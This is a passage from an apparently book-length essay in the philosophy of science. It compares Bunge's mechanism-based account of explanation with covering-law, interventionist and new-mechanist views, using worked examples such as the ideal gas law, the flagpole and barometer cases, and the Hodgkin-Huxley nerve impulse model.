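With the overall formula for photosynthesis, we can calculate that 264 grams of carbon dioxide and 108 grams of water make 180 grams of glucose and 192 grams of oxygen. The formula is general and easy to test, but it leaves out light, the leaf, and every step between the ingredients and the products.

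It is also misleading about the water. The oxygen gas that plants release comes from water molecules, which the plant splits with the energy of sunlight. Six water molecules contain only six oxygen atoms, whereas six molecules of oxygen gas contain twelve. The plant must therefore split twelve water molecules, and six new ones form later in the process:

6CO₂ + 12H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂ + 6H₂O

Subtracting six water molecules from each side gives the usual formula, much as substitution removes M from the equations for the amplifiers. In 1941 chemists tested where the oxygen comes from by giving algae water that contained a heavy form of oxygen, which then appeared in the gas the algae released. An explanation that meets Bunge's criteria would describe how chloroplasts, the green bodies in a leaf's cells, capture light, split water and store the energy in two carrier molecules. It would also describe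 how a cycle of reactions uses those carriers to build sugar from carbon dioxide. The laws of chemistry govern each step, and chemists can test the steps separately.

Bunge's 1997 article discusses the tendency of fertility to fall as incomes rise. The link puzzles people because richer parents could afford more children. It connects two properties of a whole society, and in Bunge's philosophy such properties are real but do not act on anything. Only concrete things act, and in a society these are mostly people who work, talk or fight with one another. He therefore explained such links through individuals. A change in the society alters people's circumstances, they behave differently, and their behaviour adds up to another change in the society.

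In one possible version of the mechanism, parents who depend on their grown children for support in old age have a reason to want several. Higher incomes let people save or pay into pensions, which weakens that reason, so couples have fewer children and the birth rate falls. In another version, a parent who stays at home gives up more pay as wages rise, so each child costs more. Both versions produce the same relation between income and fertility. But if the first is correct, a new state pension should reduce births even if wages stay the same, whereas the second gives no reason to expect that. Both versions are therefore testable. They do less well on the criterion about laws, because no known law fixes how many children a couple will have when their pension improves.

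Newton's law of gravitation nearly reverses the position, since the law is superb and the process is missing. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. Let m₁ be the mass of the Sun and m₂ that of a planet on a circular orbit. A planet moving at speed v needs a force of m₂v²/r to hold it on the circle, and v is 2πr/T if T is the length of its year. Setting the two forces equal gives

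T² = 4π²r³/(Gm₁)

so a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to go round.

The Sun and planets are a concrete system, and astronomers have thoroughly tested Newton's law of gravitation. There is also a process that keeps a planet in orbit, because the Sun's pull continually bends a path that would otherwise be straight. But the law describes nothing between the two bodies that would explain why the Sun pulls on the planet at all. The force depends on the present distance, so if the Sun suddenly moved, the pull on the Earth would change at the same instant. Newton knew that he had not given the cause of gravity and declined to guess at one. The law can therefore be part of a mechanism for orbits even though it leaves attraction as a black box.

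Einstein's general relativity supplies part of the mechanism missing from Newton's law. Matter curves spacetime, the curvature determines the planet's path, and a disturbance at the Sun takes about eight minutes to affect the Earth. Bunge had long treated space and time as derived from things and their changes. In his last years he took the detection of gravitational waves as a compelling reason to count spacetime as a material thing, which would make it part of the system in which the process happens. Physicists had used Newton's law for more than two centuries before Einstein offered such a mechanism, and few of them would have agreed that the law explained nothing. The example supports Bunge's claim that some theories go deeper than others better than it supports his harsher claim that mere descriptions explain nothing.

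### Regress, laws and parts

Sadovnikov asks where an explanation of the drying shirt should stop. If we don't understand drying until we know about the molecules, presumably we don't understand the molecules until we know what makes them stick to cloth, and so on forever. He concludes that an explanation by mechanism is only a covering-law explanation with more premises, and that Bunge could replace "mechanismic hypothesis" with "law" throughout.

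The regress is less damaging than it looks, because someone can learn how a shirt dries without learning why water sticks to cotton. Bunge's ranking by depth allows for such partial progress. But to use this defence, he would have to give up the view that a shallow explanation brings no understanding. The extra premises also let us infer something about the hot iron, which we could not do from "wet clothes dry in sunlight" alone. Sadovnikov is right that the longer explanation still consists largely of laws, but Bunge never denied this. He distinguished laws that describe a process from laws that only relate its beginning to its end.

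Bunge did not always keep to that distinction. Sadovnikov notes that in one book Bunge presents Tocqueville's observation that people revolt when oppression starts to ease, rather than when it is worst, as both a social law and a social mechanism. By Bunge's own standard it looks like a descriptive law, because it relates oppression to revolt without explaining how people come to act together.

Bunge's treatment of the Soviet Union raises a more serious difficulty. In a 1998 book, he wrote that no known laws explain its collapse. Yet the same book contains a diagram in which Gorbachev's reforms lead to debate and confusion among individuals, these lead to demoralisation and indiscipline, and the state collapses. If every mechanism requires a law, it is hard to see how the diagram could explain anything. Bunge could answer that laws are properties of things and exist whether or not scientists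 have stated them. The collapse could then have had a lawful mechanism that nobody can yet state, but the diagram would be only a sketch of an explanation.

Scholars also dispute whether social science has laws. Bunge offered ten examples in 1999, including the claims that poverty stunts physical development and that modernisation tends to replace extended families with nuclear ones. Sadovnikov replies that the first is closer to biology, and that the second describes a single historical episode, which cannot support a law. *Laws and Mechanisms in The Human Sciences* (Sampaio, 2018) contrasts an older tradition, in which science explains by laws, with a newer movement that seeks mechanisms to open the "black box" of correlations. Bunge rejected this choice and required both laws and mechanisms.

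Bunge conceded that most social regularities hold only in certain places and periods, but added that the same is true of laws in chemistry and biology. In photosynthesis, for example, some bacteria use hydrogen sulphide in place of water and release no oxygen. If a law may have limits like these, Bunge's demand comes close to Woodward's requirement that a generalisation stay invariant under some range of interventions. Many biologists and some economists could meet that demand, and it excludes far less than the slogan about laws suggests.

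Other critics want a mechanism to include parts and structure. Watchmakers use the word this way when they say that the mechanism of a stopped watch is intact. In Bunge's terms, the watch is a system, the arrangement of its gears is its structure, and its mechanism is the turning of the gears, which has stopped. Plenge suggests that Bunge's early work blurred these categories and that he separated them only as he developed his theory of systems.

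Much of this quarrel is about words, as long as the explanation covers the arrangement of the parts somewhere. The arrangement matters because the same gears in a different order would move a clock's hands differently. Bunge agreed that a structure could help to determine what happens without causing it. For example, the layout of a production line might affect how much a factory makes, although only the workers and machines do anything.

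Philosophers disagree in substance, not just in terminology, about what makes a part relevant to a mechanism. The new mechanists, who revived the idea of mechanism, usually count the parts that help to produce the phenomenon. Gomez Gutierrez and Guerrero Pino, in *Explicación causal y mecanicista*, suspect that this is circular, because we choose the parts that account for the phenomenon and then explain the phenomenon by citing them. They take from Bunge the idea that a process is relevant because of the laws that govern it. But they don't follow him completely, since they still define a mechanism as consisting of interacting parts.

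Laws alone cannot do this job. A beating heart makes a thumping noise in accordance with the laws of physics, but the noise does not help to move the blood. To show that the noise is irrelevant, we must argue that the blood would flow just as well if somebody muffled it. That is a claim about an intervention, and it also offers the new mechanists a way out of the circle.

In *Mechanisms as Miracle Makers?* (2005), Zenonas Norkus made a broader criticism of the "mechanismic approach" in social science and history. He argued that definitions of "mechanism" multiply because people want incompatible things from mechanisms. Some social theorists hope that mechanisms can replace a scientific theory of individual behaviour, and they define a mechanism as a law-like regularity that nobody has fully specified. Quantitative researchers want help in deciding whether a correlation is causal, so they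 need robust processes that a model can represent. Qualitative researchers often study processes so fragile that they may happen only once, and their accounts are closer to stories.

Bunge could reply that he is responsible only for his own definition. He requires laws, which fits the robust processes of the quantitative researchers and seems to rule out the stories. But his own account of the Soviet collapse is such a story about a single event. The criticism therefore applies more to how Bunge used his definition than to the definition itself.

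### Bunge and the later mechanists

Bunge had published the core of these ideas by the mid-1960s, but philosophers usually trace the revival of mechanism to Peter Railton's work of 1978 and Wesley Salmon's of 1984. Salmon's history of four decades of work on explanation does not mention Bunge, although Salmon also gave processes a central place. In one of his examples, which Gomez Gutierrez and Guerrero Pino retell, an aeroplane needs a longer runway on a humid day. Water molecules are lighter than those of nitrogen and oxygen, so humid air is less dense and provides less lift. Bunge would have recognised this as a step down into the system, with density as the intermediate variable.

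The 2015 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms did not either. It traces the new mechanists' ideas to other writers, including Herbert Simon, who described complex systems as nested hierarchies of nearly independent parts. This may help explain why the new mechanists included parts and their organisation in the definition of a mechanism, whereas Bunge included only the process.

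Social scientists gave Bunge more attention. The sociologist Charles Tilly tried to apply his programme to the boundaries between social groups, and proposed five mechanisms that change them: encounter, imposition, borrowing, conversation and shifts in incentives. Tilly claimed that identifying mechanisms would explain such boundaries better than any law covering all boundaries, but said that he did not try to prove this in his article.

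## Whether an input-output relation can explain anything

### The barometer and the flagpole

A sharp fall in a barometer reading often precedes a storm, because low air pressure causes both. Suppose that a storm always followed such a fall. We could then deduce tonight's storm from this regularity and the morning's reading. On Hempel and Oppenheim's covering-law account, the deduction should also explain the storm, but it plainly doesn't, since the storm would arrive even if we broke the barometer.

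A defender of the account could reply that the regularity isn't a law, since barometers break. The flagpole is harder to dismiss. Light travels in straight lines, so if the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a vertical pole that casts a shadow of length s on level ground has the height

h = s × tan θ

When the sun is about 37° above the horizon, tan θ is 0.75, so a 16-metre shadow implies that the pole is 12 metres high. The premises are true, the law belongs to optics, and the deduction is valid. But the pole is 12 metres high because somebody ordered one of that length, not because of its shadow. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height does give a good explanation. Both deductions satisfy the covering-law account, so it can't distinguish the good explanation from the bad one.

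The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses both examples to argue that explanation is more closely tied to causation than to prediction. Cummins reports in *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"* (2000) that few philosophers still defend the covering-law account, because it is open to so many counterexamples of this sort.

The barometer reading does not explain the storm because it has no effect on it, and the same is true of the shadow and the pole. Adding intermediate steps, such as details about the mercury, would not make either example explanatory. Likewise, inferring the metal case's input from its output does not explain the input. In Y = 6X, X causes Y, so the two counterexamples do not settle whether the relation explains anything.

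### The mechanists' argument and the gas law

The new mechanists object to some uses of input-output relations even when the input is a cause. Carl Craver and David Kaplan, two philosophers of neuroscience, define phenomenal models in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Their definition lets such a model include modulators, which change how the input affects the output, like the volume knob on a radio, as long as it leaves out the causal structure inside. The argument against phenomenal models runs:

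1. To explain why a regularity holds, one must give information that goes beyond the regularity.
2. A phenomenal model only restates the regularity.
3. Therefore a phenomenal model does not explain why the regularity holds.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is hard to deny. Someone who asks why gases expand when heated already knows that they do, and learns little from seeing that fact restated in symbols. The conclusion is narrower than it may look, since it concerns only why a regularity holds.

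Two critics took mechanists to be claiming much more. Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, which appeared in a book in 2017, compares mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanations and holds that models of both kinds can explain. Michael Rescorla argued in 2018 that many successful explanations do not seem mechanistic at all, and gave the ideal gas law as an example:

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. The equation does not mention molecules. Rescorla accepted that a theory of molecules could add to the law's explanatory power, but held that the law explains something even without it.

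Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reconstruct the criticism as follows. Mechanists supposedly hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes its mechanism. They also hold that the gas law does not describe a mechanism. They must therefore deny that citing the law and a rise in temperature can explain why a balloon expanded. Scientists routinely give explanations like this, so a theory that ruled them out would fit scientific practice badly.

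Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists need not accept the first step. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because the law relates the heating to the swelling. This is a *causal-history* (or "etiological") explanation, which cites earlier causes of an event. If we ask instead why gases expand when heated, the gas law only describes the expansion more exactly. Answering that question requires a *constitutive* explanation, which describes the parts of a system and how their organised activities produce its behaviour.

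The distinction comes from Wesley Salmon's 1984 work. Siegel and Craver illustrate it with the kidney, which keeps the concentration of salts and other substances in the blood steady. One can explain this ability by how the kidney developed in the embryo and how natural selection shaped it, or by what its parts are doing now. They therefore replace the supposed first step with a weaker claim that an explanatory model must describe either a relevant earlier cause or a relevant feature of the underlying mechanism.

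Stuart Glennan, another mechanist, suggested to Siegel and Craver that the difference might lie in what we explain, since the popping of a balloon is an event and the expansion of heated gases is a regularity. His suggestion fits the balloon example, but in the kidney example a single regularity can have explanations of both kinds, so they kept their distinction between kinds of explanation.

To give a constitutive explanation of the gas law, a physicist describes the molecules. Take a cube with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m that moves back and forth between two opposite walls at speed u. Whenever it hits the right-hand wall it reverses, which changes its momentum by 2mu, and it comes back after a time 2L/u. Dividing the change in momentum by the time gives an average force of mu²/L on the wall. The wall has an area of L², so the pressure is mu²/L³, or mu²/V. With N molecules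 that do not affect one another, the pressures add up, and

pV = Nm⟨u²⟩

where ⟨u²⟩ is the average of u². The hotter a gas is, the faster its molecules move, and m⟨u²⟩ equals kT, where k is a constant of nature. It follows that pV = NkT, which is the gas law, since Nk and nR are the same number. Heating a gas makes its molecules hit the walls harder and more often, and the walls of a balloon give way.

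### Phenomenological laws and phenomenal models

Siegel and Craver think that the critics conflated two problems. The words "phenomenological" and "phenomenal" are easy to confuse, and philosophers have called a law *phenomenological* for several reasons. Some mean that it mentions only observable things. Such a law can still explain, just as "the car stopped because the tank was empty" is an explanation that mentions only observable things.

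Others mean that the law describes only a correlation. Salmon imagined a child who asks why the waves are creeping towards her sandcastle and is told that the tide regularly comes in and goes out. He called this a very primitive explanation. Siegel and Craver point out that low tide does not cause high tide. If somebody could prevent a low tide without changing anything else, the next high tide would still come, because it depends on the positions of the moon and the earth. A law of this kind fails to explain the high tide for the same reason that a barometer reading fails to explain a storm.

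The gas law is phenomenological in another sense, which Siegel and Craver trace to John Stuart Mill, because it follows from deeper laws, here those that govern molecules. But its variables include real causes, since heating a gas can make it expand. A phenomenal model, by contrast, is phenomenal because it leaves out information about a mechanism, which is a defect only when someone wants to know how the mechanism works. The same equation can therefore explain why a balloon popped without explaining why gases expand.

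Salmon himself denied that the gas law is explanatory. He thought that causes and effects must be linked by an unbroken chain of physical interactions, each passing on something such as energy or momentum. In a gas, molecules carry these quantities, and the law leaves out the molecules. In 1989, Woodward objected that Salmon's view would discredit much of cognitive psychology. Siegel and Craver suspect that Woodward later aimed the same objection at mechanists who no longer shared Salmon's theory of causation. Craver, Kaplan and Glennan had all taken their account of causal relevance from Woodward.

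### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward holds that to explain something is to show how it depends on other things. An explanation should let us answer what he calls *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, about how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on one of its causes. It usually does this with a generalisation that is invariant under some of those interventions, a requirement with a history in economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward's framework also counts many true causal claims about particular events as explanatory, because they answer questions of this kind.

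The barometer and the flagpole are easy cases for the account. Pushing the barometer's needle down would not cause a storm, and shortening the flagpole's shadow with a second lamp would not shorten the pole.

Anna's balloon shows what the gas law adds. Suppose that it holds 5 litres at 20°C, or 293 degrees above absolute zero, and that the rubber gives way at 5.8 litres. If the pressure inside stays roughly constant, the volume grows in proportion to T. At 80°C, or 353 degrees, the gas would fill

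5 × 353/293 ≈ 6.0 litres

so the balloon pops on the way. At 60°C it would have reached only about 5.7 litres, so it would have survived if Anna had stopped there. The calculation also needs the strength of the rubber, which the gas law does not give. That is why the law only helps to explain the popping.

An ideal intervention on the temperature would affect the volume only by warming the gas. A hairdryer might also soften the rubber, so the balloon could pop at a smaller volume than calculated.

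The equation also does not determine which variable will change. If Anna had heated the same gas by the same amount in a sealed steel flask, its volume would have stayed almost the same and its pressure would have risen by about a fifth. The gas law requires only that the product pV rise by that much, so predicting whether the pressure or the volume will rise requires knowing about the container.

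The gas law cannot answer questions about things it has no variables for, such as what would happen to the pressure if the molecules attracted one another more strongly. In the derivation from molecules, we can at least see which assumption we would have to change, namely that molecules do not affect one another. Molecules that attract one another hit the walls less hard, so the pressure would be lower. Real molecules do attract one another and take up space, which is why the law becomes inaccurate at high pressure.

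Woodward's test also exposes a weak point in the mechanists' second premise. Suppose a student keeps a sealed sample of gas at a steady temperature and finds that pV never changes, however far she pushes in the piston. The gas law partly explains this, because pV depends only on the amount of gas and its temperature, and she changed neither. The law also implies that pV would have risen if she had let the gas warm up, which goes beyond the regularity she found, even though the law is a phenomenal model. The premise is therefore true only when the model covers no more than the regularity we want to explain. A mechanist can accept this, since temperature and the amount of gas are causes that the student held constant, and can then ask why pV = nRT holds.

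Rescorla applied Woodward's account to vision, where many psychologists use Bayesian models. In these models, the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with assumptions about which scenes are likely. A round patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common, the probability that the patch is a bump equals the probability that the light comes from above. Someone whose visual system puts that probability at 0.9 should see a bump, but if it were 0.3, the same patch should look like a dent.

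A Bayesian model can thus explain why a person saw a bump on a particular occasion, and what the person would have seen after growing up under different lighting. Siegel and Craver agree with Rescorla about that, but add that the model does not explain why the visual system behaves roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Neuroscientists have begun to look for an answer. Some suggest that people learn such assumptions over long periods and store them in how neurons in the brain's sensory areas respond. This search for a mechanism is good evidence that scientists treat the two questions as different.

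### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a test for when a model explains instead of merely redescribing. They called it the *model-to-mechanism mapping* requirement, or 3M. It has two clauses about successful explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience:

- (a) The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, whether that mechanism produces, maintains or underlies it.
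- (b) The dependencies that the model posits among those variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components. The dependencies may be mathematical, and the causal relations may be quantifiable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the requirement a minimal reading, on which a constitutive explanation must convey some information about the underlying mechanism. It need not include every detail, and a model with more details does not necessarily explain better. How many details are enough is a separate question.

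One of the models that Kaplan and Craver examined describes what happens when people wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At a slow tempo, people can keep the fingers in step or exactly out of step. If they start out of step and the metronome speeds up, their fingers suddenly fall into step. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

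dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

φ is 0° when the fingers are in step and 180° when they are exactly out of step. In the model, a small disturbance near 180° dies away if b/a is greater than ¼ and grows if b/a is smaller. Because b/a falls as the tempo rises, at some tempo the out-of-step movement becomes unstable and the fingers switch to moving in step.

Neither φ nor the tempo stands for a part of the nervous system or anything such a part does. The equation therefore fails the mapping requirement unless someone interprets a and b in terms of nerves and muscles. But an experimenter can speed up the metronome, and we can use the equation to predict what will happen. By Woodward's standard, the equation helps explain why a person's fingers switched when they did.

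Woodward's own example was a kind of artificial network that can recover a whole memory from a fragment. Such networks leave out most facts about real neurons, but he held that they explain if they accurately capture the dependencies in real neural structures. Siegel and Craver largely agree, because a network that captures how the brain's memory system is organised meets the mapping requirement even if its units do not look much like neurons. Matching only the brain's inputs and outputs would not meet that requirement.

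The critics' misunderstanding is partly understandable, because Kaplan and Craver state without qualification in the abstract of their 2011 paper that models in the field explain a phenomenon only if their elements map plausibly onto the mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, therefore read them as claiming that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Siegel and Craver apply the requirement only to constitutive explanations, which makes it easier to defend.

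### The sleeping pill and the metal case

In a comedy by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a *dormitive virtue*, meaning a power to cause sleep. Philosophers have since used the joke as the model of an empty explanation. Saying that a sleeping pill makes people drowsy because it has a dormitive virtue only repeats that it makes them drowsy. A graph of how quickly people fall asleep after each dose would be far more precise and more useful to a doctor, but it would not explain why the pill makes people drowsy either. An explanation that meets the mapping requirement might describe how the drug binds to receptors on nerve cells and strengthens the effect of a chemical that makes the cells less likely to fire.

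The phrase "dormitive virtue" is less empty when we are asking why one person fell asleep on one night. Suppose Anna took a pill from an unmarked bottle and fell asleep during dinner. If we learn that the pill had a dormitive virtue, we know that it was not a vitamin tablet and that she would probably have stayed awake without it. This explanation is thin, but it has the form Woodward asks for. Neuroscientists can also find it hard to avoid such phrases. Siegel and Craver leave open whether neuroscientists who refer to the "tuning" of cells in the visual system are describing a mechanism or just promising that someone will find one.

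The metal case shows the same thing more clearly. Suppose its output is 12 volts. Y = 6X helps to explain why, since the input was 2 volts and an input of 3 would have produced 18. If we ask why the output is always six times the input, Y = 6X only restates the fact, whereas M = 2X and Y = 3M satisfy both clauses of the mapping requirement. M corresponds to the voltage on the wire, and the factors 2 and 3 correspond to what the amplifiers do. M = 3X and Y = 2M also include an intermediate variable and give the same outputs, but they don't explain the factor of 6 here, because no amplifier in the case triples the input.

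Each equation in the correct pair is an input-output relation for one amplifier. It would be odd if two such relations could together explain a third when neither could explain anything alone. On Siegel and Craver's distinction, this problem doesn't arise. Y = 3M helps to explain why the output has a particular voltage given the value of M, though not how the second amplifier triples its input. Combined with M = 2X, this equation also helps to explain a regularity in the larger system that contains both amplifiers.

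If its inputs are causes, an input-output relation can help explain why an output took one value rather than another, and how the output would have changed if the inputs had been different. It can also explain a narrower regularity that holds because some of those inputs stayed fixed. It cannot explain why the relation itself holds, or what would happen if someone changed a part of the system that the relation leaves out.

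### Where the two camps still differ

Siegel and Craver want to treat Woodward's theory and the mechanists' as complementary, with the mechanists supplying an account of constitutive explanation. Woodward has suggested to them that his theory may need less help than they think, because facts about a mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for an input-output relation to be true. Siegel and Craver accept this but reply that many other conditions must hold. For example, Y = 6X is true only while the power supply is on and the case has not been dropped in water, but neither condition is a step between X and Y. Their reply seems right, because a list of conditions does not by itself show which ones describe the mechanism's working parts.

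Interventions alone do not easily pick out the parts either. Siegel and Craver consider a scientist testing whether a brain region is part of the mechanism for completing memories. Three findings suggest that it is, but all three could hold even if the region contributes nothing. The region becomes active when people complete a memory, but it may only be receiving signals from the region that completes it. Patients who lose the region can no longer complete memories, but swelling after the injury may have damaged its neighbour. Stimulating the region makes people report complete memories, but the stimulation may have spread.

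Craver has proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if intervening on the part can change the whole and intervening on the whole can change the part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter consider this idea incoherent, and there are several rival proposals. Philosophers also have no agreed rule for how far down a constitutive explanation should go, whether to cells, molecules or fundamental physics.

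Philosophers also disagree about whether mechanisms deserve a special place in explanation. Some mechanists, including Peter Machamer and James Bogen, distrust Woodward's approach because they think it gives only "behaviourist" relations between inputs and outputs, with too little about the activity that turns one into the other. Woodward argues in *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013) that many biological systems plausibly call for explanations that are not mechanistic, or only slightly so.

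*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) defends explanations that describe steps without assigning them to parts. For example, we can explain how a person multiplies 27 by 14 on paper by breaking the task into simpler abilities, such as recalling that 4 times 7 is 28, carrying the 2, and adding up the rows. This explanation has many intermediate variables, including the carried digit, but identifies no component of the brain. Weiskopf holds that such explanations can meet the standards Craver set for mechanistic ones. Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini have argued that such explanations are unfinished sketches of mechanisms. The two sides can agree about every step in the multiplication and still disagree about whether the explanation is complete before anyone has found the parts that carry out those steps.

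## How much internal detail an explanation needs

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, although nobody then knew what in a nerve cell's membrane lets the current through. Philosophers still disagree about whether the equations explained the impulse or only described it, which bears on whether an explanation can be complete before anyone has found the parts involved.

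### Fitting the equations

The voltage inside a resting nerve fibre is typically 60 to 70 thousandths of a volt (mV) below the voltage outside. An impulse, or *action potential*, is a brief rise and fall of the inside voltage that travels along the fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, explained it by two flows of ions across the membrane of the squid's giant nerve fibre. Sodium ions flow in quickly and raise the voltage, then potassium ions flow out and lower it. Both flows depend on the membrane's *conductance*, a measure of how easily each kind of ion can cross. The conductances depend on the voltage and the flows change the voltage, which creates feedback.

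The current I through a square centimetre of membrane is

I = C dV/dt + gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ(V − Vₗ)

Here V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value, and C measures how much charge the membrane stores. Each of the other terms multiplies a conductance by the voltage that drives one kind of ion. Vₖ is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium across the membrane, and Vₙₐ is the same for sodium. The constants gₖ and gₙₐ are the membrane's maximum conductances for the two ions. Because n, m and h vary between 0 and 1, n⁴ and m³h give the fraction of each conductance available at a given moment. The last term covers a small leak of other ions.

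The variable n changes according to

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. The variables m and h obey equations of the same form, with rates of their own.

Hodgkin and Huxley obtained all this from the *voltage clamp*, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to do so. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current by comparing fibres in sea water with fibres in a solution where choline replaced the sodium. When they raised the voltage and held it, the potassium conductance rose only after a delay. When they returned the voltage to rest, the conductance began to fall at once. The fourth power of n reproduces the delay, which n alone does not. If n starts at 0 and approaches 1 with a time constant of 1 millisecond, n⁴ is only 0.02 after half a millisecond, 0.16 after one and 0.56 after two. If n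 then falls from 1 to 0 with the same time constant, n⁴ drops to 0.14 within the first half millisecond.

One of their curves shows how the fitting worked. With the voltage 63 mV above rest, the potassium conductance levelled off at 15.3 units, and they put the maximum at 24.3. The final value of n is the fourth root of 15.3/24.3, or 0.891. A time constant of 1.7 milliseconds best matched the rise, so α is 0.891/1.7, or 0.52 per millisecond, and β is 0.109/1.7, or 0.064. They did the same at eleven other voltages, added results from other fibres, and looked for simple formulas to fit the points. A fifth or sixth power would have matched the delay better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the complication.

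Sodium needed a different treatment because its conductance rises and then falls while the voltage stays fixed. Either one variable with a more complicated equation or two variables with simple equations could have reproduced this. Hodgkin and Huxley used two variables because that was easier to apply to the data. In m³h, m produces the rise and h produces the later fall, which physiologists call *inactivation*.

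Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations without using any recording of an impulse. When they then let the voltage vary freely and solved the equations step by step, they got an impulse of about the right size, shape and speed. The smallest disturbance that set off an impulse was about 6 mV in the calculations and about 8 mV in a real fibre. The main unexplained error was that too much potassium crossed the membrane in each calculated impulse.

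### Particles in the membrane

The fourth power suggests a physical picture. Suppose potassium can cross at a given place only when four similar particles are all in position. If each is in position with probability n, independently of the others, all four are in position with probability n⁴. The picture for sodium has three activating particles and a fourth that can block the way.

Hodgkin and Huxley described this picture but warned that it was unlikely to be correct. They wrote that other equations could no doubt have fitted the data equally well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. But in the next paragraph they claimed to have established that simple changes in permeability in response to voltage were "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena.

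Hodgkin and Huxley's data did exclude some mechanisms. They had earlier supposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule ferried sodium across the membrane. Such carriers would have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and the recordings showed no sign of it. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, points out that one can convey information about a mechanism by describing what it is not like, without referring to any of its parts. Hodgkin and Huxley could also infer that whatever moved in the membrane behaved as though it carried about six charges, because a 4 mV change in voltage could multiply the sodium conductance by about 2.7, whereas a particle with a single charge would need about 25 mV to have that effect.

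Later biologists found that ions cross through *channels*, proteins that form water-filled pores. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, compares these channels with the guesses of 1952. The potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape as it opens, but they twist the pore open instead of travelling across the membrane. A "ball-and-chain" structure can plug the mouth of a channel, much as the blocking particle was supposed to. The estimate of the charge was also accurate.

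The match between the fourth power and the four subunits is less impressive than it looks, since Hodgkin and Huxley admitted that a fifth or sixth power would have fitted better. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls the agreement between the equations and the channels "merely fortuitous". That seems fair for the number four but is too harsh for the charge, which Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from how steeply conductance depended on voltage.

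### Did the model explain the impulse in 1952?

Craver thinks that the Hodgkin-Huxley model did not explain the action potential, or explained it only in part. He likens the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear by combining circles that need not correspond to anything in the sky. The formulas for n, m and h reproduce how the conductances change, but a table of measured values could have done the same. In this respect he regards the model as merely phenomenal. He grants that the equations, together with what physiologists knew about ions and membranes, gave a *mechanism sketch*, with a gap where the explanation of the conductance changes should be. In his view, biologists filled that gap only when they worked out how ion channels operate.

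Craver also objects that an equation alone does not specify which of its variables are causes. This is true, but Hodgkin and Huxley interpreted their equations causally and tested that interpretation by controlling the voltage.

In *Causes without Mechanisms*, Weber (2006) argues that neither the curve-fitting nor the false assumptions about particles affected the model's status as an explanation. He relies on two of Woodward's criteria, invariance and the possibility of changing each generalisation separately. The choline experiments illustrate the second, because removing the sodium outside the fibre changes the sodium term but not the potassium term. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner defends the model on different grounds. He calls it an "emergent unifier", whose simplifications yield an explanation above the level of molecules instead of a reduction to them.

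Levy argues that what Craver treats as a gap is an *abstraction*, a deliberate omission of details that would not help. He distinguishes how a single molecule changes its conductance from how a great many molecules together produce an impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley could say little about the first. To explain the second, they needed to suppose only that the membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or closed, and that the voltage sets each gate's chance of being open independently of the others. If there are 10,000 gates and each has a 30% chance of being open, the number open will usually be within 100 of 3,000. The total conductance is therefore almost smooth, although each gate opens and closes abruptly and at random.

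Physiologists later confirmed this account without knowing the structure of a channel. In 1980 Sigworth and Neher reported recordings from single sodium channels, whose currents switched on and off in steps at irregular times. The sum of several hundred such recordings resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. By then, other researchers had adapted the equations to other nerve cells by changing which currents they included. Connor and Stevens added a second potassium current in 1971 to model cells from gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs.

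Levy argues persuasively that the equations remain useful, but is less persuasive about how much of the gate picture they contain. The same equations would hold if every patch of membrane changed its conductance gradually, without gates. Levy concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated the picture explicitly, though they argued that many ions must cross at each active site and that these sites must be fairly sparse.

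By 1952 there was a good explanation of why the voltage rises and falls, in terms of two conductances that change at different speeds, but nobody had explained why those conductances depend on voltage. Craver and Levy can agree on both points. They disagree about whether this gap made the explanation of the impulse itself defective. Levy has the better case, because once we know how a channel's conductance changes, knowing its structure adds nothing to the explanation of the voltage curve.

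### Arguments for leaving details out

More detail can make an explanation worse. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall imagines a model of a neuron that tracks every atom. It would describe organised parts and how they interact, as mechanists require, but nobody would accept it as the explanation of why the neuron releases its chemical signals. Removing detail does not necessarily help. A model that cuts the neuron into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next, is simple and true but just as unsatisfying. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no adequate rule for choosing the right parts or the right level.

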